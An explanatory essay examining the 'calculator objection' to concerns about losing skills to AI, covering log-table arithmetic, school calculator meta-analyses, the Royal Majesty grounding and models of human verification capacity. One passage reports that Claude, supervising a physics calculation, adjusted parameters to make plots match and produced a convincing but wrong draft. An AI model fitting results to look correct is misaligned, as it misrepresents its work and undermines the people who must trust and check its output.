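# The calculator objection: when losing a skill to a reliable tool is harmless

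## What the calculator objection claims

The calculator objection holds that losing skills to artificial intelligence (AI) should be harmless because people have handed skills over to machines many times before without harm. For example, hardly anyone multiplies with logarithms any more, and according to the argument, nobody lost anything they still needed. The name comes from the pocket calculator, whose arrival in classrooms in the 1970s started a similar debate. It is called an objection because people mostly raise it in reply to someone else's warning.

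In conversation, the calculator objection tends to be only a line or two long. Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, recalls a presenter on an education panel saying, "Generative AI is like a calculator. It's just a tool." Kotsko, in *Spare Capacity*, calls another version, "People said the same thing about the calculator!", typical and glib. Inframethodology's *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools* recounts a fuller version from a teacher on a training course about writing and AI. The teacher said that everyone relies on calculators now, very few exams ban them, and no catastrophe followed. The teacher also compared asking what a math student should be able to do without a calculator to asking what a carpenter should be able to do without a screwdriver.

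Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. People have lost earlier skills, such as hand computation, to reliable tools.
2. Those losses did no harm.
3. AI tools resemble those earlier tools in the ways that matter.
4. So losing skills to AI tools will do no harm.

Few people dispute the first premise, though it depends on the tool being reliable. The second is a claim about history, and Kotsko rejects it. As far as he can tell, people did get worse at mental arithmetic and lost a feel for numbers, so someone who mistypes a figure has no "gut check" to catch the slip. He allows that the trade may have been worth it. His account is a personal impression, however, and in *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues find no general erosion of skill in several decades of school studies.

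The third premise receives most of the criticism. Voinea and colleagues divide a task into input, transformation and output, and note that a calculator handles only the transformation. It can add up a restaurant bill and divide the total, but the diners still have to know which numbers to add and why to divide. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can frame the problem, solve it and interpret the answer. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, adds that a calculator is dependable within its narrow domain and gives no answer outside it, whereas a language model can give fluent but wrong answers with no sign of where its competence ends.

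A defender can reply that an analogy doesn't need an exact match. Decoherency's *The Calculator Moment* (2025), a blog post by a working astronomer, argues that the comparison is about life before and after the pocket calculator, not how the device works inside. But the post also requires that the tool be cheap and widely available, that it rarely fail, and that its failures be obvious to the user. In August 2025 the astronomer judged that ChatGPT had reached that point or come very close. Even in this defense, the third premise depends on conditions, so someone could accept the whole argument for one AI tool and reject it for another.

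The conclusion also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is only that losing a skill does not prove harm, which is hard to deny, and the calculator example is enough to support it. On the strong reading, there is no need to examine the particular skill or tool. Supporting that claim requires the third premise to hold for AI tools in general.

### Multiplying with a table

The argument relies on a skill that most living people never had, which is using logarithms to multiply. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Numbers in between have fractional logarithms. Because log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, anyone with a printed table of logarithms can replace a multiplication with an addition.

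*Log tables*, a teaching resource from Underground Mathematics, includes the problem of calculating 336 × 6290 to three significant figures. With four-figure tables, the steps are as follows.

1. Write both numbers in standard form: 3.36 × 10² and 6.29 × 10³.
2. Look up 3.36 in the table and find the digits 5263. These go after the decimal point, and the 10² contributes a 2 in front, so log 336 = 2.5263.
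3. Look up 6.29 and find 7987. The 10³ contributes a 3, so log 6290 = 3.7987.
4. Add the two logarithms: 2.5263 + 3.7987 = 6.3250.
5. Set the 6 aside and look up 0.3250 in a second table, of antilogarithms, which runs the other way. The entry is 2.113.
6. Put the 6 back as a power of ten: 2.113 × 10⁶, or 2,110,000 to three figures.

The exact product is 2,113,440, so the result from the tables is accurate to about one part in 5,000. Powers were even easier. One problem on a 1952 school exam was to calculate 1.152 × 3.902³ ÷ 5.463². A student with tables could triple the logarithm of 3.902 and double that of 5.463 instead of multiplying out the cube and the square.

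When a number fell between the entries, the user had to interpolate. The *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook*, an old workshop manual, works through a case in which the decimal part of the logarithm is .883991. The table has .883945 for 7655 and .884002 for 7656. These entries are 57 units apart in the last place, and .883991 is 46 units above the lower one, so the number is 7655 plus 46/57, or 7655.807.

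A person doing all this already relied on a tool, a printed table of logarithms that someone else had computed. "Nobody computes logarithms by hand any more" therefore conflates two skills, computing the table and using it to calculate, and the students of 1952 had only the second.

A slide rule applies the same idea with two sliding scales, on which each number is marked at a distance proportional to its logarithm. Sliding one scale along the other adds the distances, and the user reads off the product. This removes the look-ups and the written addition but loses some precision. *What is a Logarithm table?*, a web page that draws on the memories of people who used these aids, describes slide rules as easy to use but not reliably accurate. The user also has to place the decimal point. If the scale shows something near 2-1-1, the user needs a rough estimate to tell whether that means 2.11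 or 2,110,000 (300 × 6,000 is 1.8 million, so it must be the latter).

Electronic calculators, which became common only from the late 1970s, removed the need to read a slide rule's scale and estimate where the decimal point goes. The user still has to know that the problem calls for multiplying two particular numbers, and to notice if the answer is absurd.

Estimating was a by-product of the older methods, which makes the second premise harder to check than it looks. Inframethodology relays horror stories from teachers of quantitative methods, whose students fail to notice that a spreadsheet result is off by three orders of magnitude, or negative when it should be positive. The stories are secondhand, and the students' failures could have other causes. But they suggest that asking whether we needed the skill is too narrow if practicing it also maintained another.

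### Offloading, deskilling and checking

Using a log table is a form of *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside the head, such as paper, a calculator or an AI model, to do part of a mental task. *Deskilling* happens when a person, an occupation or a community loses a skill because a tool or a new division of labor means they no longer use it. People can offload without deskilling, as when an accountant uses a spreadsheet all day but can still do long division.

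Whether a tool deserves trust is a separate question. A *specification* states which output is correct for each input, independently of the tool. Arithmetic provides one for multiplication, so 336 × 6290 is 2,113,440 regardless of what a device displays. No comparable specification exists for a good summary of fifty research papers. *Verification* means showing that a tool meets its specification, or that one particular output is correct. An engineer might verify a whole line of calculators once, while a user verifies a single answer by doing the calculation a different way.

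*Fallback competence* is a person's or group's ability to do or check the task without the tool. Voinea and colleagues quote a fear from 1975 press coverage that children would be unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead." This fear concerns fallback competence in its most literal form, but the definition leaves open whether the child needs the ability or it is enough that somebody has it.

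### Fading, never learning, no longer needing

People say that a skill "was lost" of quite different events. Sometimes it fades in a person who had it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports early evidence of this among physicians and software engineers who rely on AI, along with a survey of US health-care workers in which 77 percent of the physicians worried about it happening to them. (The worry, of course, is not evidence that it has.)

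In other cases, a newcomer never acquires the skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomized experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school math students. Students who practiced with a largely unrestricted chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice work than classmates without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later unaided exam. A second group used a tutoring version that steered them toward working the problem themselves. They scored 127 percent higher on the practice work and no worse on the exam. AI help therefore did not always impair learning, and practice scores did not show when it would.

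Sometimes the need for a skill disappears, and reading log tables is the standard example. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, proposes the word "unlearning" for deskilling that a person chooses because the skill no longer has any value to them. Belshaw thinks the real issue is who gets to decide that the skill has no value.

The calculator objection relies on examples of skills that people stopped needing, but the warnings it is meant to answer are mostly about skills that fade, or never form, while somebody still needs them. The objector therefore has to show that a skill handed over to AI is obsolete in the way log tables are, and obsolescence is often harder to judge than that example suggests. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, a mathematician's advice to students, Aougab (2026) says he cannot remember ever needing an exact solution to a differential equation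 in his research, but that practice in finding them helped make him a mathematician. Computer algebra systems (programs that manipulate formulas as well as numbers) made routine many calculations that once counted as research, yet nobody seriously proposed to stop teaching integration. Some advisers now tell their students to give up the old ways of studying mathematics altogether, which Aougab thinks is as misguided as dropping integration would have been.

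Whether a calculator does harm also depends on when a person starts using it. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) treats the calculator as harmful to children who are still learning basic numeracy and as roughly neutral for anyone who has mastered mental arithmetic. Osano likewise thinks the move to calculators stayed safe partly because schools taught the foundations first.

### Who makes the comparison

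Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-known user of the analogy. In January 2023 he said that "we adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class," as reported in Business Insider's *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns* (2023), though he granted that ChatGPT was a more extreme case. That June he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words," according to The Japan Times (2023). Voinea and colleagues found technology writers and educators using versions of the phrase. Altman calls the old alarm over calculators overblown in Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), and gently mocks the idea that math education would end once nobody had to calculate a sine by hand.

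These remarks claim less than the full objection. Altman was mostly saying that schools would adapt, which could be true even if students lost something. His position has also shifted. In Huge Conversations' *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), the interviewer suggested that people had also offloaded thinking to the calculator and had gone on to harder math problems. Altman answered, "It's different," and added that some people clearly use ChatGPT to avoid thinking, while others use it to think more than they ever have. The Next Web's *Sam Altman's underrated AI fear* reports that he has since named "cognitive atrophy" as a risk that gets too little attention.

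Rodriguez Louro suspects that the analogy persists because it suits the companies, since a neutral tool needs no audits. That may be so, but people with nothing to sell also use the argument, and some apply it to research itself. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) places AI in a line of tools from the first mechanical calculators to computer algebra, and calls its use in research "a natural continuation of the scientific tradition of tool adoption." Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, also see AI as a natural evolution of human tools, but they note that earlier tools mostly changed secondary parts of the profession, such as how results circulate, while AI can automate much of the creative work.

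### Why scientists are a special case

*The Mathematician's Assistant* adds the condition that a human expert must rigorously verify the final work. Such a condition doesn't matter for most calculator users, because a shopper who can no longer do long multiplication loses only that skill. But scientists use the same skills to produce results and to check them, including other people's, and readers who can't check the results themselves rely on scientists having done so. If AI takes over producing results and scientists lose those skills, they may no longer be able to check the results either.

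*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) contrasts science with driving. Society may accept that people forget how to drive, in exchange for safety and convenience, but when an AI system proposes an unexpected result, somebody has to know enough to evaluate it. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) extends the worry to peer review, where scholars who never developed the skill would have to rely on AI-written reviews.

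Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude, Anthropic's language model, through a real calculation in theoretical physics. Claude produced a professional-looking draft in three days, but it was wrong. Among other things, the model had adjusted parameters to make plots match. Schwartz caught the errors, one of them because a logarithmic term looked suspicious to him after years of working out similar terms by hand. A beginner would have had no reason to question that term.

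The obvious reply is that better models will make fewer such errors. Ergosphere answers that better models will also widen the range of problems an agent can take on, and that the supervisor will still need to know what the answer should look like. This is probably truer in some fields than in others. In mathematics, as Klowden and Tao explain, software such as Lean can check a proof step by step once someone has put it into a formal language. Astrophysicists have no comparable program for checking a doubtful plot.

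## The case that losing old skills is progress

Those who worry about scientists assume that somebody will still need the skills that AI takes over. People who welcome offloading question that assumption. Some go further and argue that people must give up old skills to have time for new ones.

### When the need disappears

The fullest version of the argument is in carlolc's *No, AI won't deskill students*, a blog post about the University of Chicago's decision to give all its students, staff and faculty access to Claude. The author grants that people value skills for many reasons, including independence and the pleasure of being good at something, but argues that the fear of deskilling is a fear of losing abilities we still need. We no longer need to do long division on paper, so on this view it would be odd to call the loss of that ability deskilling.

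The post then presents a dilemma about any task a student might hand to an AI model. If the model isn't good at the task, the student still needs the skill, at least to catch the model's mistakes. A student who never learned it will submit poor work and get a poor mark, and wanting to avoid that is a reason to learn. If the model is reliably good at the task, the student probably doesn't need the skill and can drop it without harm.

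The case is messier when a student does need the skill but finds out too late to learn it. The author blames the marking, arguing that students copied and crammed long before AI, and that if shallow work can pass, the university already had a problem. The author concedes that AI makes the problem acute, because evading the work now takes a student almost no effort.

Part of this dispute is about what "deskilling" means. If it means losing a skill to a tool, whether or not anyone still needs the skill, then calculators did deskill people at long division. Whether or not we call it deskilling, the claim worth testing is that the loss was harmless.

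The dilemma works well for a classroom with a competent examiner but less well elsewhere, because its first half relies on someone who knows the right answer and marks the student down. A researcher working on an open question has no such examiner and may learn of a mistake years later, or never. "Good at the task" is also a matter of degree. If a model gets 98 answers in 100 right, its users need the skill for the other two, but they can go for weeks without seeing any sign that they need it.

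Another possible objection to the post is that nobody can judge work they couldn't have produced. The author thinks this confuses judging with producing. A good editor can say exactly what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one, and many football coaches were mediocre players. Working out a proof trains judgment because it makes a person weigh each step, but a teacher could also train judgment directly, by having students assess proofs and correcting their mistakes. If so, Schwartz could have learned to distrust a strange logarithmic term without years of deriving such terms by hand. The author may be right, but the examples don't establish it. A mediocre player has still played a lot of football, and the post offers no evidence that people who only ever judged became good at judging.

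The author makes two exceptions. Some things are easier to learn early, before a student can rely on a machine, and a few people, such as pilots and surgeons, need skills they couldn't learn in time if their equipment failed. Otherwise, the author puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a skill. A reader replied under the post that lifting heavy weights yourself is still beneficial even if a machine can reliably lift them. The dilemma doesn't resolve this objection because it covers only what the task produces and leaves out how doing it affects the person.

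### Freeing attention

A second argument is that attention is scarce and routine work uses it up. Its classic source is *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) by the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. He wrote that civilization advances as people become able to perform more of their important operations without thinking. He thought that cultivating the habit of thinking about what we are doing, as copybooks and speechmakers advise, was the opposite of what people should do. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

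Dividing one large number by another took mathematical talent until Arabic numerals made it a routine that ordinary schoolchildren could follow. Mathematicians could then put their effort into harder problems.

Defenders of AI tools make the same argument. In the Atlantic essay *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Appiah gives the example of accountants after the arrival of VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program. They no longer had to add up columns of figures, so they could spend more time on tax strategy and risk analysis. According to carlolc, skill moves this way to wherever it has become useful, which is a reason to want offloading rather than merely tolerate it.

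But Whitehead's schoolchildren could still divide. Somebody who does a calculation automatically can slow down, work through it step by step and find a mistake, whereas somebody who has handed it to a calculator may not be able to. Both save the same attention, but only the first keeps a skill to fall back on. The saved attention also doesn't necessarily go to harder problems. Altman, for example, has remarked that some people use ChatGPT to avoid thinking.

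### Alarms since Plato

The third argument is historical, and it usually begins with the *Phaedrus*, Plato's dialogue from the fourth century BCE. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Thoth offers King Thamus writing as a way to improve memory and wisdom. Thamus refuses because he thinks writing will make people forgetful and lead them to mistake the appearance of understanding for the real thing. Socrates agrees, and complains that written words can't answer questions.

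We know about Socrates' objection to writing because Plato wrote it down, and people often tell the story as a joke at Socrates' expense. Appiah is fairer to him. Bards in oral cultures carried whole epics in their heads, and writing made that ability unnecessary. A reader can also agree with an argument without having to defend a view, whereas Socrates' companions had to defend theirs. But the critics missed what writing would make possible, including law, reliable history and science. Appiah finds a similar pattern with the sextant, satellite navigation and the calculator: "individual virtuosity waned, but overall performance advanced."

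This suggests one reason why warnings about lost skills tend to be exaggerated. People know which skills they are about to lose but can't foresee the new ones a tool will make possible. Before the microscope, there were naturalists but no microscopists, so nobody assessing the new instrument could have counted skill in microscopy among its benefits.

Appiah also thinks that critics measure the wrong thing when they test people without their tools. In one study, after doctors had used AI for three months to help find polyps during colonoscopies, their unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points. But in another study, which pooled data from 24,000 patients, AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 percent. (The figures are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other.) Appiah argues that if doctors and AI together save lives, it would be irresponsible for doctors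 to work alone out of pride. On this view, a small loss of individual skill is acceptable as part of a larger joint gain, at least while the AI system is working.

The list of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. It includes only tools that people kept, partly because they worked, so any such list will look reassuring. Appiah doesn't rest his case on it. He thinks most deskilling is benign in the long run, but he also describes an "erosive" kind, in which basic abilities waste away and nothing replaces them. He worries most about the possible loss of judgment and imagination, which people use every day and can't keep as a backup.

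### What happened in schools

The argument has to rely on history for writing and sextants, but for calculators there are experiments. From the 1970s on, researchers taught the same material to some classes with calculators and to others without them, then compared the results. Several reviewers later combined the studies by *meta-analysis*, which pools many results into an average.

The usual unit is the *effect size*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. An effect size of 0.3 in favor of calculators means the average student in the calculator group did as well as a student at about the 62nd percentile of the other group.

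The first large analysis was Hembree's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which he and his adviser, Donald Dessart, turned into a much-cited article in 1986. The analysis drew 529 effect sizes from 79 reports. When average students used calculators alongside traditional teaching, their paper-and-pencil skills improved, both in exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills. In every grade, students who used calculators also had a better attitude toward mathematics and more confidence in their ability.

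Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, the thesis behind an article of 2003, updated this work with 53 newer studies and 307 effect sizes. Ellington separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that didn't, and the difference was large. These are the average effects on computation:

| Group | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
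|---|---|---|
| Low-ability students | +0.30 | +0.51 |
| Mixed-ability classes | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.32 |
| Studies of graphing calculators only | −0.27 | +0.09 (not significant) |

The left-hand column is the relevant one for deskilling because it shows what students could do on their own. Weaker students gained, and the effect on mixed classes was about zero. The average effect on high-ability students was negative, but results varied too much between studies for Ellington to draw a conclusion. The negative result for graphing calculators (handheld devices that also plot equations) is statistically significant, but Ellington estimates that two more studies showing no effect would be enough to cancel it.

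Loveless (2004), in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, reports the same contrast for computation in general. The average effect was 0.43 across thirteen studies that allowed calculators in the test, and 0.03, practically zero, across fifteen that didn't. So most of the apparent benefit to computation came from using the calculator during the test. Critics in the 1970s had predicted a loss of skill, but even in tests without calculators the average effect was not negative.

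The same research gives a rough check on Whitehead's argument. If calculators free attention for harder things, students who learn with them should become better at those things, even when working without a calculator. In Ellington's analysis, they became slightly better at solving problems on paper, with an average effect of 0.12, but their grasp of concepts didn't measurably change. Some of the saved attention seems to have gone to harder things, though not very much of it. Voinea and colleagues note that the gains were larger in courses that teachers had designed around the calculator, but Ellington points out that in such courses nobody can separate the calculator's effect from that of the new materials.

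### Calculators on top of arithmetic

These results support the calculator objection, and people who cite them are right that schools didn't see the collapse many feared. But the students in the experiments were also learning arithmetic by hand. Hembree's finding is explicitly about using calculators "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction." In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, educators at schools that had taken up calculators in the 1980s said they were supplementing paper arithmetic, not abandoning it. One elementary school still held a weekly speed test in the basic operations, with prizes for the highest scores.

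The experiments compare arithmetic plus calculators with arithmetic alone, so they don't show what happens when children are given calculators instead of being taught arithmetic. The evidence is also sparsest at the ages when that would matter most. Hembree's data include very little from Kindergarten through Grade 2. Fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's 2003 article included children in Grade 4 or below, and Loveless quotes her advice to restrict calculators in those grades to experimentation and developing concepts. Ellington also found too little data for a firm result on how long skills lasted, and none on whether paper-and-pencil skills carried over to new situations.

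One small experiment suggests that using a calculator does less harm to children's learning when they already know the basics. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third graders spend a class period on multiplication problems, either working out the answers themselves or reading them off a calculator. Children who knew few multiplication facts did better on later tests if they had worked out the answers. The more facts a child already knew, the smaller the advantage. Kmicikewycz said that calculators can help children "who already have a strong foundation in basic skills" (Vanderbilt University, 2008).

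American schools in the 1990s ran something like a crude trial of teaching less arithmetic on paper. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had recommended spending less time on paper computation in 1989, and according to Loveless, all but two states had modeled their standards on the council's by 2000. Calculator use in classrooms rose over the same decade. Loveless found that nine-year-olds' scores on the paper computation items in a long-running national test rose by 7 percentage points between 1982 and 1990, then fell by about 2 by 1999. Seventeen-year-olds' scores on fractions fell from 76 percent correct to 56 percent in the 1990s, although they improved at percentages.

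Loveless doesn't claim to know the cause. Possible causes include calculators and the new textbooks, which covered computation less. The fractions result also comes from only three test items. But if schools had cut back on hand arithmetic because of calculators, we might expect roughly this pattern, and the classroom experiments would not have picked it up.

Part of the same test shows that a calculator can hide a missing skill. A random sample of the nine-year-olds in 1999 could use calculators on ten items that the others did on paper. The children with calculators available got 85 percent right, and those without got 57 percent. In multiplication the figures were 88 percent and 43 percent. Anyone who saw only the higher figures would conclude that American nine-year-olds could multiply. Loveless also left out word problems, so the children didn't have to decide which operation to use.

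None of this makes calculators bad for children. A 2018 British evidence review, quoted in the Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, recommends that primary students not use calculators every day but that secondary students have freer access. It adds that students whose teachers combine calculators with mental and written methods tend to get better at arithmetic, and to use the calculator less but more sensibly. This supports using calculators to supplement those methods, but the calculator objection needs a case for replacing them, which the school research doesn't provide.

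### The estimate that slide rules required

Slide-rule users had to estimate the size of every result, but calculator users can skip that step. The school tests were poorly suited to detecting this drawback.

Slide rule users had to estimate the size of every answer to place the decimal point. Calculator users no longer need the estimate for that, so they don't get the same regular practice. But they still need some sense of how big the answer should be to catch typing errors, such as an extra zero that turns the answer to 336 × 6290 from 2,113,440 into 21,134,400.

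Engineers and teachers held this theory at the time. Appiah writes that some engineers feared the pocket calculator would weaken their number sense. He also recalls that the physicist Victor Weisskopf was troubled by his colleagues' growing reliance on simulations. When they brought him their printouts, he told them, "The computer understands the answer, but I don't think you understand the answer." In the Los Angeles Times, the textbook author John Saxon said that he knew three-fourths of any number because he had worked it out "over and over," and that children who missed this practice at the right age would never make it up.

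The big reviews come close to measuring the loss, but they don't measure it directly. Ellington reports that Hembree looked at estimation and found that calculators had a positive but not statistically significant effect. She meant to test this again but found no usable data. She also describes a 1981 review in which teachers said that students with calculators were more likely to check whether an answer was reasonable before moving on, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

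Even a firm result from these studies wouldn't settle the matter, because they compared calculators with pencil and paper. A student doing long multiplication on paper gets the decimal point from the written method and, like a calculator user, doesn't need to estimate. Later experiments tested whether people would notice wrong answers from rigged calculators, but they don't show whether slide-rule users would have noticed more.

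Judging by the reviews, the loss of the slide-rule habit is therefore plausible but has barely been measured, and it may be too late to measure it much better. A fair test would compare people who trained on slide rules with otherwise similar people who trained on calculators, and the youngest people who trained on slide rules are now mostly in their sixties.

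## Three conditions for a safe loss of skill

The school experiments tested one tool, the pocket calculator. Children who used it alongside ordinary arithmetic lessons came to little harm, and people who make the conditional reply to the calculator objection accept that. But they think calculators were safe because of particular facts about them, so anyone who defends another tool has to show that the same facts hold for it. Osano warns that the precedent "cannot be invoked as though the answer were known."

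In the version of the objection examined here, losing a skill to a tool is harmless under three conditions: someone has verified the tool, its failures are detectable, and someone can still do the task without it. A pocket calculator does well on all three. Engineers can test it against the rules of arithmetic, a flat battery leaves the screen blank, and plenty of people can still multiply on paper. Examples from navigation at sea show why each condition matters when it is missing.

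### A ship seventeen miles off course

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it kept steering by these estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship off its track.

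Only the cable had broken. The flaw was in how the devices worked together, and nobody had looked for it. Aerospace engineers routinely do a *failure modes and effects analysis*, which examines how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. The Board concluded that such an analysis of the ship's bridge system would probably have revealed its shortcomings. Verification therefore has to cover the conditions in which people will use a tool, since a GPS receiver that passed every test with its antenna attached could still help run a ship aground with the antenna disconnected.

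The officers could have made up for the missing analysis by noticing the failure. The receiver sounded an alarm, but only for one second and in the chart room behind the bridge. Its screen also showed the change of mode in very small letters, while the main console looked the same as before. A loud, continuous external alarm was available, but the installer hadn't connected it. A failure is detectable only if someone who can act on it is likely to notice it, and a brief beep in another room doesn't make that likely. By contrast, we soon notice when a thermostat breaks, because we can still feel whether a room is too hot or too cold. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* gives the same reason for its claim that a thermostat deskills nobody.

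The Royal Majesty also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. Comparing its position with the GPS position would have exposed the error. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, a watch officer testified that he considered Loran a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The backup did not prevent the grounding because the crew needed to know that the GPS had failed before they would turn to it.

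### When everyone can see that the tool has failed

Fallback competence matters most when the tool's failure is obvious. In *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) asks readers to imagine a naval vessel thousands of miles from land when all its navigation systems stop working. The systems may have passed every test, and everybody on the bridge can see that they are down, but the crew still needs to find the ship's position.

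The US Navy had largely given up its solution to this problem, celestial navigation, which finds a position by measuring the angles of stars. Its reserve officer program stopped teaching the skill in 2000. Arneson says the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006, though the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that this happened in 1998. "We went away from celestial navigation because computers are great," an Academy instructor told the newspaper. "The problem is, there's no backup." The Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, mainly out of concern about cyberattacks, although an electrical fault or a satellite malfunction could have the same effect.

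This is weaker evidence than the grounding, because the Navy was acting on a danger it could foresee and no ship had yet been lost for lack of a sextant. But the reasoning applies to any work that must continue when the tool fails.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on detecting errors. Suppose people use a tool 1,000 times and it gives 20 wrong answers, an error rate of 2 percent. A person working without the tool gets 5 percent wrong but catches 80 percent of those mistakes.

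| | Errors in 1,000 uses | Share caught | Errors left unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, alert user | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Tool, inattentive or unskilled user | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| Person without the tool | 50 | 80% | 10 |

The number of unnoticed errors is the number of uses × the error rate × the share of errors that nobody catches. With these figures, the tool does better than the person only when its users catch more than half of its errors. We can't tell from the error rates alone (2 percent for the tool, 5 percent for the person) which of them leaves more mistakes in the finished work.

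The same formula also shows when users no longer need to catch a tool's errors. The unaided person lets through 10 errors in 1,000, or 1 percent, so a tool that errs less often than that will do better even if its users never catch a mistake. Defenders of the pocket calculator can reasonably say that it passes this test easily. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, though, and one misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can matter more than a hundred rounding errors.

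A bigger problem is that people can catch a smaller share of errors over time. Someone who has done a task by hand for years might catch 90 percent of a tool's errors at first but only 20 percent a decade later. The tool would be as good as before, but the unnoticed errors would rise from 2 to 16. Giving up the tool might not bring the number back down to 10, because a person who can no longer recognize a wrong answer has probably become worse at producing right ones.

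Gan and Gan (2026) model this process mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. An organization's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, and the organization decides how much to spend on keeping them in practice. In a numerical illustration, staff catch 86.8 percent of errors with the weakest checker and 99.3 percent with the best one while the checker is working. But with the best checker, extra human skill adds little, so the organization stops paying for routine practice. When that checker first goes down, staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for staff who had the weakest checker.

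These figures come from a model, so they show that a better tool can leave people less prepared, but not how often this happens. The organization in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because practice doesn't seem worth the effort, so the result doesn't depend on complacency. In an emergency, the organization can partly compensate by flagging more work as suspect. If staff wrongly flag 20 percent of the sound work instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of the errors.

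*The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a similar "reliability paradox". Suppose people gain skill by diagnosing a tool's failures and lose it on the cases they leave to the tool. To keep their skill constant, they have to work through a share of cases equal to

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the tool's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from a failure, and γ is how quickly the skill fades. If we set φ to 1 and γ to 0.01, just to see how the formula behaves, a tool that fails 5 percent of the time requires people to work through about 17 percent of cases. At a failure rate of 1 percent the share is 50 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 91 percent. A more reliable tool provides fewer failures to learn from, so people have to stay involved in more cases to get the same practice.

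The paradox disappears only if checking a correct answer teaches people as much as diagnosing a failure. That is unlikely for someone who just glances at the answer. It is closer to true for someone who works out the answer again, but that person saves little labor.

### Whether all three are needed, and whether they are enough

None of the three conditions is necessary in every case. Car makers can already rely on catching a tool's errors instead of verifying the tool. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, which Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues describe in *ISO 26262*, engineers rate each software tool by whether its errors could make the car unsafe and how likely they are to catch those errors. If they are likely enough to catch them, they don't have to qualify the tool, for example by testing it extensively. According to Siemens, the 2018 edition of the standard uses the same scheme.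 In one set of 37 tools, 11 would have needed qualification. The engineers reduced that to one by adding checks, such as inspecting a log of the commands sent to a compiler.

Verification in the broad sense is still possible here, because it includes showing that a particular output is correct. But the engineers now have to do this for every output.

People don't need to be able to detect a tool's errors if those errors are rare or trivial enough, and they don't need to be able to do the work themselves if it can wait. A second tool is often a sensible fallback. A shopper whose calculator dies, for example, can usually borrow a phone. Slotosch and colleagues recommend using independently developed tools for the same purpose, but warn that such tools can fail together if they share a component. A person who can do the work by hand is much less likely to make the same error.

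Fallback competence is harder to do without altogether, because verification and detection often rely on it. Someone has to know what a right answer looks like to test a tool or suspect an error in its output.

All three conditions have to keep holding over time, because skill can fade after an organization has satisfied itself that its staff could take over, and new training takes time to work. In Gan and Gan's example, training takes four periods to have any effect, and staff lose 10 percent of their remaining skill each period. If the organization needs 1 unit of skill at all times, it has to start with 1.372 units (1 divided by 0.9³). If it starts retraining people only after the tool fails, it will be short of skill until the training takes effect.

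The conditions also concern only whether the work gets done correctly. Someone who values exercising a skill for its own sake, like a person who lifts weights that a machine could lift, would lose something even if the tool did the work correctly. If that loss counts as harm, meeting all three conditions isn't enough to make losing a skill harmless.

### Other explanations of why the calculator was safe

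Osano names two conditions: students learned the basics first, and the tool did only a limited part of the work. A calculator can't formulate a model, construct a proof or explain a result, so students who used one still had to learn to do those things. Osano argues that generative AI removes this protection because it produces plausible output at every level, from arithmetic to explanation. Teaching the basics first is still possible, but someone has to decide to do it.

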